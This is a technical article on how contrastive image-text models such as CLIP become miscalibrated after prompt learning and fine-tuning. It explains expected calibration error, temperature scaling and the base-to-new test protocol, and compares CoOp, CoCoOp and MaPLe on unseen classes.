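# Miscalibration of contrastive image-text models after fine-tuning and prompt learning

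## How CLIP turns similarity into confidence, and how calibration is measured

A contrastive image-text model has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to map a picture and its caption to nearby points in a shared space. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP can classify images without any training on the specific categories. A user lists the candidate class names, and the model returns the name whose text best matches the image. It also returns a probability for that name, which is its confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. If a model labels a hundred images at 80% confidence each and about eighty of the labels are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

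CLIP comes fairly close to this ideal on many photo collections. But practitioners often train it further on a few labelled images, which raises accuracy on their own task and tends to worsen calibration. The model mostly becomes overconfident (its confidence exceeds its accuracy) on classes missing from the extra training and on images of a different kind from those it was trained on. This matters when decisions depend on the model's confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes low-confidence images to a physician, where a mistake made with high confidence would go unreviewed.

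### From similarity to probability

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (the WIT dataset). Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. An image encoder and a text encoder turn each image and caption into a vector of length one, called an embedding. Training increases the cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching images and captions and decreases it for all mismatched combinations in the batch. For unit-length vectors, cosine similarity is the dot product. In effect, the model learns to pick the right caption for each image from the 32,768 in the batch, and the right image for each caption.

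Classification reuses that test with fewer options. The user puts each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the prompt for class *k* into a text embedding $t_k$. The image encoder turns the image into an embedding $v$. The model then computes

$$z_k = s \cdot \cos(v, t_k), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $s$ is the logit scale, about 100 in CLIP, and the scaled similarities $z_k$ are the logits. The second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$ that sum to one. The class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction, and that $p_k$ is the confidence. "Zero-shot CLIP" means the original model used this way, with hand-written prompts and no further training.

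Suppose an image's similarities to three class prompts are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27. With a scale of 100, the logits are 30, 29 and 27. Only the differences between logits affect the softmax, so we can subtract 30 from each before taking exponentials, which gives 1, 0.368 and 0.050. These sum to 1.418, so the confidence is 1/1.418, or about 0.71. Without the scale, it would be 0.34, barely above the one in three expected from a random guess. The scale also makes confidence very sensitive to small changes in similarity. If the second similarity drops from 0.29 to 0.28, confidence rises from 0.71 to 0.84, though the predicted class is the same and no more likely to be right.

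Radford and colleagues made the scale a learned parameter, starting from about 14, and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that every CLIP model in its study had ended up exactly at the cap. The value of 100 was therefore chosen to keep training stable, not to calibrate the probabilities on a task such as classifying pet breeds. There is still some reason to expect decent calibration, because the cross-entropy loss used in training is a proper scoring rule. As Minderer and colleagues note, with infinite data its minimum is a perfectly calibrated model. For CLIP, though, that argument applies to captions within a training batch, so it doesn't guarantee calibration over a short list of class names in a fixed template.

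The wording of the prompt is also part of the classifier. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points with the template "A photo of a {label}." and by another 3.5 points by averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates. A calibration figure for zero-shot CLIP therefore describes the model together with its prompts.

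### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that nearly all later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, predictions with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

This definition covers only the predicted class. A stricter one would require the probability assigned to every class to match that class's true frequency.

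No test set has enough images at a confidence of exactly 0.80 to check the definition directly, so researchers group predictions into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident bins below it, and underconfident bins above it. The diagram doesn't show how many images are in each bin, and a large gap may come from only a dozen images, so many papers print a histogram of confidence next to it.

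Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ images in total and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 images. Sixty fall into a bin with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, and the other forty fall into a bin with average confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.60. The first bin contributes 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 to the expected calibration error (ECE) and the second contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the ECE is 0.08, or 8%.

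That figure does not show that the first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident. If the signs are kept, the errors partly cancel, and 6% minus 2% leaves an average overconfidence of 4%. The direction matters because a correction that lowers all confidences would help the sixty images in the first bin and hurt the forty in the second.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 images in a single bin, the same predictions give an average confidence of 0.76, an accuracy of 0.72 and an ECE of 4%, because wide bins let opposite errors cancel. Narrow bins hold few images, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model has a bin of 25 images with a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and deviations in either direction add to the ECE. At a true accuracy of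 90%, the standard deviation is 6 points.

The inflation therefore depends on accuracy, which can seriously distort comparisons. In a family of image classifiers, Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between ECE and classification error, but whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. Adaptation changes CLIP's accuracy by ten points or more on some tasks, so comparisons before and after adaptation are open to the same distortion. Binning also varies between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers means little.

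Calibration can also change because accuracy changes. If training raises accuracy from 72% to 80% while average confidence stays at 76%, the model goes from overconfident to underconfident. A low ECE does not make confidence scores useful, however. A model that assigned 72% confidence to its answer for every image and was right 72% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores could not be used to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

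### Temperature scaling

The most common fix is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized. It divides all logits by one positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. *T* is chosen to maximize the likelihood of the true labels on a set of images held out from training. This is a form of post-hoc calibration because the model's weights don't change.

In the running example, *T* = 2 turns the logits 30, 29 and 27 into 15, 14.5 and 13.5, and confidence falls from 0.71 to 0.55. With *T* = 0.5, confidence rises from 0.71 to 0.88. The first class stays the most probable in both cases, because dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the logits. Temperature scaling therefore never changes the predictions or the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property.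 They also proved that a higher temperature always increases the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are.

The loss is convex in 1/*T*, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the best temperature. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model classifies every calibration image correctly, the best temperature is zero and all confidences go to 100%, which matters when labelled images are scarce. With enough data, adjusting this one parameter works very well. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. The method relies on the calibration and test images coming from the same distribution, which is no longer true when the test includes new classes.

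Some papers use "temperature" for a number that divides the logits and others for one that multiplies them, so "raising the temperature" can lower or raise confidence. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) uses the word both ways. A footnote describes CLIP's 100 as a temperature "used as a multiplier", but the paper's correction divides by a temperature *T*. The "learned temperature of 0.01" in some papers is the same as a logit scale of 100, since dividing by 0.01 is multiplying by 100. From here on, "logit scale" means the multiplier and "temperature" means only a number that divides the logits, so a higher temperature always lowers confidence. Applying *T* = 2 to CLIP has the same effect as cutting its logit scale from 100 to 50.

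### Ways of adapting CLIP

A hand-written template may not suit the task, so prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with a few trainable input vectors, while keeping both encoders frozen. CoOp, the best-known method, fits these vectors to a small set of labelled images. Because the image embeddings do not change, any change in confidence must come from the text embeddings. Several later methods also train the image side.

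Adapters modify the embeddings that the encoders output rather than the prompt. CLIP-Adapter, for example, passes the image embedding through a small trained module and mixes the result with the original embedding in a fixed proportion.

Full fine-tuning changes the encoders' weights. Some recipes retrain only the image encoder on ImageNet labels, while others, such as FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), update both encoders. Full fine-tuning has the most freedom to fit the new task, but it can also move the model furthest from the original.

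Test-time tuning uses no labels. When a test image arrives, the method makes altered copies of it and adjusts the prompt until the predictions on those copies have lower entropy, meaning they concentrate on fewer classes. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) describes a filter that first discards the high-entropy predictions.

### Two test protocols

Most of the evidence comes from two experimental set-ups. The first is the base-to-new protocol, which *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied to calibration. Researchers split a dataset's classes into two halves, base and new. They adapt the model on the base classes, usually with 16 labelled images per class, and test it on images from both halves. The new classes are held out only from the adaptation, and CLIP's 400 million pre-training captions may well mention them.

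The protocol covers 11 datasets. ImageNet and Caltech101 contain general objects. OxfordPets, StanfordCars, Flowers102, Food101 and FGVCAircraft require finer distinctions, such as telling one aircraft model from another. SUN397 contains scenes, UCF101 human actions, DTD textures and EuroSAT satellite images. Papers usually report the average ECE over all 11, which can hide a very high ECE on one of them.

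The second protocol tests the model on new images of the same classes. Researchers adapt the model on ImageNet, again often with 16 images per class, and test it on four variants. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs gathered by the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that people recognise easily but a standard network misclassifies. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

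### How well calibrated is zero-shot CLIP?

The claim that CLIP starts out well calibrated goes back to 2021, when Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and judged CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy" on ImageNet. This was notable because CLIP was the only family not trained on ImageNet labels.

Later measurements broadly support the claim for the model that most adaptation studies use, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, report an average ECE of 3.58% on the base classes and 4.61% on the new classes of the 11 datasets. The choice of bins hardly matters for these averages: a variant of ECE with equally filled bins gives 3.62% and 4.58%. (The paper also prints a combined score under the name "harmonic mean", but its 4.10% for zero-shot CLIP is the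 ordinary average of the two figures.)

Even before adaptation, CLIP's ECE on individual datasets can be far from the average. On base classes, it ranges from 1.51% on ImageNet to 8.35% on EuroSAT. On new classes, it ranges from 1.60% on Caltech101 to 9.12% on EuroSAT, with the texture dataset DTD close behind at 8.89%. ECE can also vary within a dataset, as on Caltech101, where it is 6.49% for base classes but 1.60% for new ones. An adapted model with an ECE of 6% on some dataset may therefore have had a similar ECE before adaptation.

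Two sets of measurements exist for the second protocol. The table compares the 2025 results of Wang and colleagues with those in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), both for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. The accuracies are from the 2025 paper, and the 2026 paper's accuracies on the four variants match them to within 0.02 points.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%), 2025 paper | ECE (%), 2026 paper |
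|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 1.86 | – |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.87 | 2.44 | 3.14 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.09 | 4.88 | 4.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.81 | 8.34 | 8.33 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98 | 3.51 | 3.54 |
| Average of the four variants | 57.19 | 4.79 | 4.97 |

The results agree closely except on ImageNetV2, where ECE differs by 0.7 points. The accuracies there are practically identical, so the difference probably comes from how each team computed ECE. Calibration is worse on the variants than on ImageNet itself. Low accuracy cannot be the whole reason, because CLIP is about equally accurate on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A but has a much higher ECE on ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen to fool classifiers.

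CLIP's good zero-shot calibration does not extend to images far from everyday photographs. On pathMNIST, a set of tissue images from pathology, Wang and colleagues measured a zero-shot ECE of 29.80% on base classes, with an accuracy of 24.64%. Underconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE larger than the accuracy, so the model must be overconfident on at least some of those images. Anyone adapting CLIP to medical work therefore starts with a model that is already badly calibrated.

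Whether zero-shot CLIP counts as well calibrated also depends on the model's training data. Levine and colleagues tested openly trained versions and concluded that zero-shot CLIP is miscalibrated. The models trained on LAION, a web collection of 400 million to 2 billion pairs, had average errors between 3.17% and 6.68%. Two models trained on about 12 and 15 million pairs had average errors near 27%. Levine and colleagues disagree with Minderer and colleagues partly over what counts as good calibration. Errors of 3% to 7% overlap with the 4% to 10% that Guo and colleagues found typical in 2017, when they called modern networks poorly calibrated. "Reasonably calibrated" is a fair description of zero-shot CLIP, but "almost perfect", which Wang and colleagues say of one car dataset, does not apply to the other datasets.

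Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 conventional ImageNet models and found that both the source and the amount of training data affect calibration. Their earlier paper, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), found that zero-shot CLIP models are not consistently better calibrated than other models and are sometimes worse. The good calibration reported in 2021 was found mainly in models trained on OpenAI's own WIT data, a narrower range than these papers cover.

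The training loss may also matter. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, scores each image-text pair separately with a sigmoid function, so the probabilities for the captions in a batch need not sum to one. Tu and colleagues rate its calibration as weak. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of body postures, found that a single temperature improved calibration more for CLIP-style models than for SigLIP, and it attributes the difference to SigLIP's separate scoring. The study is too narrow to settle the cause. Nearly all the adaptation experiments start with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, a softmax-trained model from the better-calibrated WIT group, and their before-and-after comparisons may differ for a model that starts with a calibration error of 10% or 25%.

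## CoOp: why learned prompts are overconfident on unseen classes

CoOp (Context Optimization), a prompt-learning method from 2022, considerably raises accuracy on the classes used in training and keeps calibration on them about as good as before. On the dataset's other classes, the average calibration error roughly triples.

### How CoOp learns a prompt

CLIP's text encoder turns each word or word fragment of a prompt into a vector before it processes the whole sequence. In "a photo of a dog", four vectors come from the template and one from the class name. CoOp discards the template and puts $M$ trainable vectors in its place, so the prompt for class $k$ becomes

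$$[u_1, u_2, \dots, u_M, c_k]$$

where $c_k$ stands for the unchanged vector (or vectors) of the class name. The same context vectors $u_1$ to $u_M$ come before every class name. They don't have to match any real word, which gives training far more freedom than a choice among English phrases would.

CoOp trains on labelled images of the base classes. For each image, CLIP computes probabilities over the base class names. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. The gradient of this loss passes back through the frozen text encoder to the context vectors, which are the only parameters updated. In most of the experiments below, CoOp has 16 context vectors and trains for 200 epochs on 16 images per class. For the texture dataset DTD, this is 384 images in total.

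The user can apply CoOp to new classes without further training by putting the same context vectors in front of the new names. In OxfordPets, vectors trained on beagles, boxers and other base breeds then precede the names of new breeds. Training adjusted these vectors to lower the loss on the base breeds and used no images of the new ones.

### Calibration before and after CoOp

In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured ECE on both halves of the 11 datasets and averaged the results over three training runs. The figures below are ECE in percent for CLIP ViT-B/16.

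| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | Base, CoOp | New, zero-shot | New, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 6.49 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 4.08 |
| OxfordPets | 2.25 | 0.97 | 3.42 | 1.83 |
| StanfordCars | 3.74 | 2.76 | 3.31 | 12.50 |
| Flowers102 | 3.11 | 2.26 | 4.91 | 18.34 |
| Food101 | 1.57 | 2.64 | 1.83 | 3.83 |
| FGVCAircraft | 3.03 | 5.56 | 6.55 | 28.44 |
| SUN397 | 1.59 | 4.42 | 3.48 | 13.70 |
| DTD | 4.53 | 6.47 | 6.86 | 26.86 |
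| EuroSAT | 8.35 | 1.33 | 9.12 | 12.71 |
| UCF101 | 3.24 | 3.64 | 5.52 | 19.24 |
| ImageNet | 1.51 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 10.69 |
| Average | 3.58 | 2.95 | 4.43 | 13.84 |

On new classes, ECE rises on every dataset except OxfordPets, but by very different amounts. Food101 and Caltech101 stay at or just above 4%, while FGVCAircraft and DTD reach about 28% and 27%. On base classes, CoOp's ECE is higher than zero-shot CLIP's on six of the eleven datasets, but the average is stable because large improvements on Caltech101 and EuroSAT offset the increases.

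Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got 14.58% on new classes and 3.07% on base classes. The two papers share authors and code, so this is not an independent replication, but it gives an idea of the noise. The figure for FGVCAircraft rose from 28.44% to 32.12%, and the figure for EuroSAT from 12.71% to 15.50%. The zero-shot average for new classes also rose, from 4.43% to 4.61%, entirely because the value for DTD changed.

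The 2024 paper also breaks down the results for new DTD classes by confidence level. After CoOp, the model is overconfident in every bin that contains predictions. The gap between confidence and accuracy is largest, at 41.6 points, for confidences between 80% and 90%, where fewer than half of the predictions were correct.

Other image encoders have the same problem, although the evidence comes from a single dataset. On the new classes of Flowers102, Wang and colleagues found an ECE of 15.72% with a ResNet-50 encoder, 21.07% with ViT-B/32 and 18.34% with ViT-B/16. They also varied the number of training images per class. Accuracy tends to improve with more images, but the new classes remained miscalibrated in every setting they tried.

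### The text-divergence explanation

The main explanation comes from the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. CoOp leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so training can lower the loss only by moving the text embeddings. For an image with embedding $v$ and correct class $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the text embedding of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_k} = s\,(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])\,v$$

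where $s$ is the logit scale and the indicator equals one for the correct class and zero for the others. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction. It pushes the correct class's embedding toward the image and pushes every other embedding away, hardest where the wrong class has a high probability. CoOp can make these moves only indirectly, through the shared context vectors, but they are the moves that lower its loss.

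The pressure doesn't stop once the model classifies an image correctly. Take the running example, with similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27 and a confidence of 0.71. Suppose the first class is correct and training changes the similarities to 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24. The logits are now 30, 28 and 24, and the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2} + e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1.138} \approx 0.88$$

The loss has fallen from 0.35 to 0.13, although the prediction is unchanged. Training makes 200 passes through a few hundred images, so the optimizer can lower the loss in this way many times. The extra confidence does little harm on base classes because accuracy rises too.

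All prompts share the context vectors, so a change that spreads the base-class embeddings can also spread the new-class embeddings. Wang and colleagues measured this spread as text divergence, the distance from a class's text embedding to its nearest neighbours among the other classes, averaged over neighbours and then over classes. On the action dataset UCF101, CoOp raised text divergence well above the zero-shot level for both base and new classes. On DTD, it also widened the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others for both groups. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the hand-written prompt, as in the method KgCoOp, text divergence and confidence both stayed closer to their zero-shot levels. This experiment is the strongest support for the explanation, because they changed the proposed cause and observed the effect.

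The geometry alone does not guarantee higher confidence. The difference between two logits is

$$z_j - z_k = s\, v \cdot (t_j - t_k) \le s\,\lVert t_j - t_k \rVert$$

so moving two text embeddings apart raises the largest logit gap that any image could produce. Whether the gap for a particular image grows depends on the direction of the movement. If the embeddings separate at right angles to $v$, the image's logits don't change at all. For base classes, the training images steer the separation in a useful direction. For new classes, nothing does, so the link between text divergence and confidence rests on the measured logits rather than on the geometry.

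Wang and colleagues also prove a small result that supports the link. They show that if the logits of two classes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, expected confidence increases with the standard deviation of that distribution. This is because confidence with two classes depends only on the absolute difference between the logits, and a larger standard deviation scales up all such differences. The result covers the step from spread-out logits to high confidence, but not the step from spread-out text embeddings to spread-out logits, and it does not address accuracy.

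In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues found that confidence and overconfidence on StanfordCars were higher for new classes whose text embeddings lay far from those of the base classes. Their distance-aware calibration later uses this pattern. Both papers connect overconfidence to the positions of the text embeddings, but the 2024 paper measures how far the new classes are from the base classes, rather than how far apart the classes are from each other.

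### Lost accuracy or raised confidence?

Overconfidence can grow because confidence rises or because accuracy falls. The text-divergence explanation is about raised confidence. Wang and colleagues' own averages over the 11 datasets show that accuracy on new classes falls by 12.6 points after CoOp, from 74.32% to 61.74%, although they call it "nearly unchanged" in support of this explanation.

They plot mean confidence for particular datasets but give no average to compare with those accuracies. We can still bound that average, because the difference between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, since positive and negative gaps partly cancel in an average. This holds for each dataset and therefore for the averages.

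- Zero-shot CLIP has an accuracy of 74.32% and an ECE of 4.61% on new classes, so its mean confidence lies between 69.7% and 78.9%.
- CoOp has an accuracy of 61.74% and an ECE of 14.58%, so its mean confidence is at most 76.3%.

Mean confidence on new classes therefore rose by at most 6.6 points and may not have risen at all. Even if it rose by the full 6.6 points, the drop in accuracy would account for about two thirds of the increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy. If zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence equalled its accuracy, confidence would have risen by at most 2 points, and the drop in accuracy would account for nearly all of the increase. On average, then, CoOp is overconfident on new classes mainly because it misclassifies more images than zero-shot CLIP does without being less confident.

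On base classes, accuracy rises from 69.49% to 82.97% while ECE stays near 3%, so by the same calculation, mean confidence must have risen by at least 6.8 points. This is more than the largest possible rise on new classes. Training makes the model more confident, especially on the classes it was trained on.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, report that prompt tuning narrows the margin between the top two classes on base-class images, causing underconfidence, and inflates it on new-class images. Wang and colleagues found wider gaps on both base and new classes, but they compared the top logit with the average of all the others. The two results need not conflict, because the second-highest logit can stay close to the top one while the rest fall. Still, a general narrowing of margins is hard to reconcile with CoOp's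 increased confidence on base classes. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the underconfidence comes from embedding collapse, in which the text embeddings of different classes crowd together.

Raised confidence is easier to see in tests where accuracy hardly changes. Wang and colleagues trained CoOp on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the four ImageNet variants. On the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy moved only from 46.09% to 45.76%, but ECE rose from 4.88% to 8.40%. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was 47.81% both before and after, and ECE rose from 8.34% to 15.34%. Lost accuracy cannot explain either increase, so higher confidence is the likely cause. On ImageNet-R, ECE fell from 3.51% to 0.80% at almost the same accuracy. A general rise in confidence would lower ECE there if zero-shot CLIP had been underconfident on that set. CoOp had trained on the class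 names used in these tests, so the results support the explanation for familiar names on unfamiliar images, but not for new names.

Both effects are large on the pathology images of pathMNIST. CoOp raised accuracy on base classes to 92.52%, with an ECE of only 1.56%. On new classes, accuracy fell from 44.71% to 31.58% and ECE rose from 15.27% to 61.28%. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence on the new classes was at most 60%, and CoOp's is about 93% if it is overconfident throughout, as it was on DTD. In that case, confidence rose by at least 33 points while accuracy fell by 13, so the rise in confidence contributed more to the miscalibration. A user who checked calibration only on the base classes would miss this problem.

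Lowering the confidence scores can make them match the 62% accuracy, but it cannot restore the correct predictions that CoOp lost. A method that keeps the text embeddings of new classes near their original positions could do both.

### CoCoOp and MaPLe

Two later methods, CoCoOp and MaPLe, also learn prompts from base classes but have much lower calibration error on new classes. CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) adapts the prompt to each image. A small network computes an adjustment from the image, and CoCoOp adds this adjustment to every context vector. MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning) trains prompts for both the image encoder and the text encoder, so the image embeddings change too. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets from the 2025 paper.

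| Method | Base accuracy (%) | Base ECE (%) | New accuracy (%) | New ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.49 | 3.58 | 74.32 | 4.61 |
| CoOp | 82.97 | 3.07 | 61.74 | 14.58 |
| CoCoOp | 80.57 | 3.60 | 72.47 | 6.14 |
| MaPLe | 82.11 | 2.75 | 73.89 | 5.46 |

CoCoOp and MaPLe keep nearly all of zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on new classes, and their ECE there is only slightly higher. CoOp and CoCoOp differ by 10.7 points in new-class accuracy and 8.4 points in ECE, so the accuracy difference is large enough to explain the calibration difference, which fits the split worked out above. Yet Wang and colleagues also found higher text divergence and wider logit gaps for CoCoOp and MaPLe than for zero-shot CLIP. Text divergence can evidently increase somewhat while calibration error remains modest, as long as accuracy stays high.

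Shorter training, as well as design, may explain why CoCoOp and MaPLe are better calibrated than CoOp on new classes. In these experiments, which use each method's usual settings, CoOp makes 200 passes over the training images, CoCoOp 10 and MaPLe 5. CoOp also has 16 context vectors, against 4 for CoCoOp and 2 for MaPLe. Results from two other methods trained for 200 passes suggest that long training is harmful mainly when nothing keeps the learned prompt close to the original. DePT, which has no penalty for moving away from the original prompt, has a new-class ECE of 14.58%, the same as CoOp's, while KgCoOp, which has such a penalty, has an ECE of 4.48%. Training CoOp itself for 5 or 10 passes would separate the effect of training time from that of design more cleanly.

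Some results are also much worse than the averages. In the 2024 measurements, CoCoOp and MaPLe both had an ECE of 15.71% on the new classes of DTD, and both were above 10% on Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft. On StanfordCars, where CoOp reached 12.50%, they had ECEs of 2.31% and 2.02%, better than zero-shot CLIP. Users of these methods therefore cannot assume that the average applies to a new dataset.

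### When base and new names compete

All the new-class figures so far come from the base-to-new protocol, which is easier than most real uses because it scores an image of a new class only against the names of new classes. A pet classifier trained on some breeds and later extended to others would have to choose among all the breeds, old and new.

Suppose a new-class image has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24 to three new-class names, and the first name is correct. CLIP predicts that name with a confidence of 0.88. If the list also contains a base-class name with a similarity of 0.31, CLIP picks the base-class name instead, with a confidence of about 0.70. The base-to-new protocol leaves out base-class names when it tests new classes, so it counts this image as a confident success even though CLIP makes a fairly confident error on the full list.

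*DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on the 11 datasets, with all class names in the list. Zero-shot CLIP classified 65.49% of new-class images correctly, about nine points lower than when the list contains only new names. CoOp lowered this figure to 57.73%, while accuracy over all images, base and new together, rose from 63.92% to 65.57%. The overall gain comes entirely from EuroSAT's satellite images, where accuracy rose from 41.40% to 59.65%, since gains and losses on the other ten datasets cancel out. On ImageNet, overall accuracy fell from 66.73% to 61.79%.

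The same authors tested whether confidence could still separate images of base classes from images of new classes. They scored each image by its highest probability for any base class name, then computed the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen base image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing gives 50%. The average fell from 80.67% for zero-shot CLIP to 75.81% for CoOp, and on ImageNet it fell from 88.34% to 77.14%. CoCoOp's average fell less, to 78.72%. After CoOp, a high probability for a base class name is therefore weaker evidence that the image belongs to any base class.

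In *OpenworldAUC*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that overall accuracy depends on the mix of base and new images. CoOp raises accuracy on base images and lowers it on new ones, so it looks better the more base images a test contains. If the test images used by Zhou and colleagues were split evenly between the two groups, their results imply that CoOp gained roughly 11 points on base images and lost roughly 8 on new ones. It would then do worse than zero-shot CLIP once new images made up around 59% of the total.

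To avoid this dependence, Hua and colleagues draw one base image and one new image at random. They count the pair as a success only if the model classifies the base image correctly among base names and the new image correctly among new names, and the base image gets the higher base-class score. On this measure, zero-shot CLIP averages 47.83% over the 11 datasets and CoOp 47.59%, so CoOp's better accuracy on base classes brings no net benefit. MaPLe reaches 57.35%. CoOp's results again vary widely, rising from zero-shot CLIP's 28.01% to 41.96% on EuroSAT but falling from 43.43% to 35.38% on StanfordCars.

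These open-world tests measure accuracy and ranking, not calibration, and the ECE of about 14% does not apply to them. Adding class names to the list lowers the probability of every name already on it, which by itself would reduce overconfidence. But it also turns some correct predictions into errors, like the one in the example. CoOp separates base and new images less well, which makes such errors harder to detect from the confidence score.

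## Temperature scaling fitted on seen classes, and corrections for unseen ones

Temperature scaling needs labelled images, and someone who has tuned CLIP with CoOp usually has them only for the base classes. Fitting the temperature on those classes and using it for all classes makes calibration on new classes worse for most tuned versions of CLIP, although it works fairly well for many models without fine-tuning.

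### Transfer in zero-shot models

In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tu, Deng and colleagues tested 35 vision-language models by fitting a temperature on one set of labels and applying it to another. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, clearly lowered ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Temperatures also transferred between coarse labels such as "spider" and fine ones such as "black widow", and from one prompt to others. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough, even for ImageNet, where that left at least 950 of the 1,000 classes without a calibration image. Levine and colleagues had found in 2023 that a given model's best temperature hardly changes with the dataset or the prompt, so one fitted on a large auxiliary dataset can be used for any task.

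A temperature fitted on seen classes should also help on unseen ones if the model errs in the same direction on both. When the logit scale is too high for classification, for example, the model is overconfident on both birds and cars, and dividing the logits by one number helps with both. The gain is smaller for a model that is already well calibrated. When Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature for OpenAI's original ViT-B/16 on the base classes of the 11 datasets in their 2024 paper, average ECE on new classes rose from 4.43% to 5.20%. The model had little miscalibration to correct, and the calibration sets were small, with 96 images for DTD and 20 for EuroSAT.

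A single temperature can also help an adapted model when the image style changes but the class names stay the same. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* reports an average ECE of 12.09% on the four ImageNet variants for TPT, which tunes the prompt at test time. A temperature fitted on source data cut this to 6.74%, while sample-adaptive logit scaling, which varies the correction from image to image, cut it to 9.97%. However, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* found that after temperature scaling, fine-tuned CLIP models still tend to be less well calibrated than zero-shot models of similar accuracy.

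### Base and new classes need different temperatures

Wang and colleagues fitted two temperatures for CoOp, one on labelled images of the base classes and one on labelled images of the new classes, then tested both. The figures are ECE in percent, averaged over the 11 datasets.

| Test images | No correction | Fitted on base classes | Fitted on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes | 2.95 | 2.57 | 13.05 |
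| New classes | 13.84 | 12.95 | 7.56 |

CoOp's confidence on base classes is already about right, so fitting the temperature on them changes little on average. Fitting it on new classes nearly halves the calibration error for those classes, but also lowers confidence on base classes, making the model underconfident there. With both groups weighted equally, the average calibration error rises from 8.4% to 10.3%. Fitting on new classes also requires labelled images of them, which the user doesn't have.

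A more flexible formula would not solve the problem if it used only the logits. Suppose a base-class image and a new-class image both have logits of 30, 28 and 24, which give a confidence of 0.88. If the model is right on 88% of base-class images with these logits but only 70% of such new-class images, the two groups need different confidences, but any function of the logits alone gives them the same one. A correction that works for both has to use other information, such as which class the model predicted or the original CLIP's output for the image.

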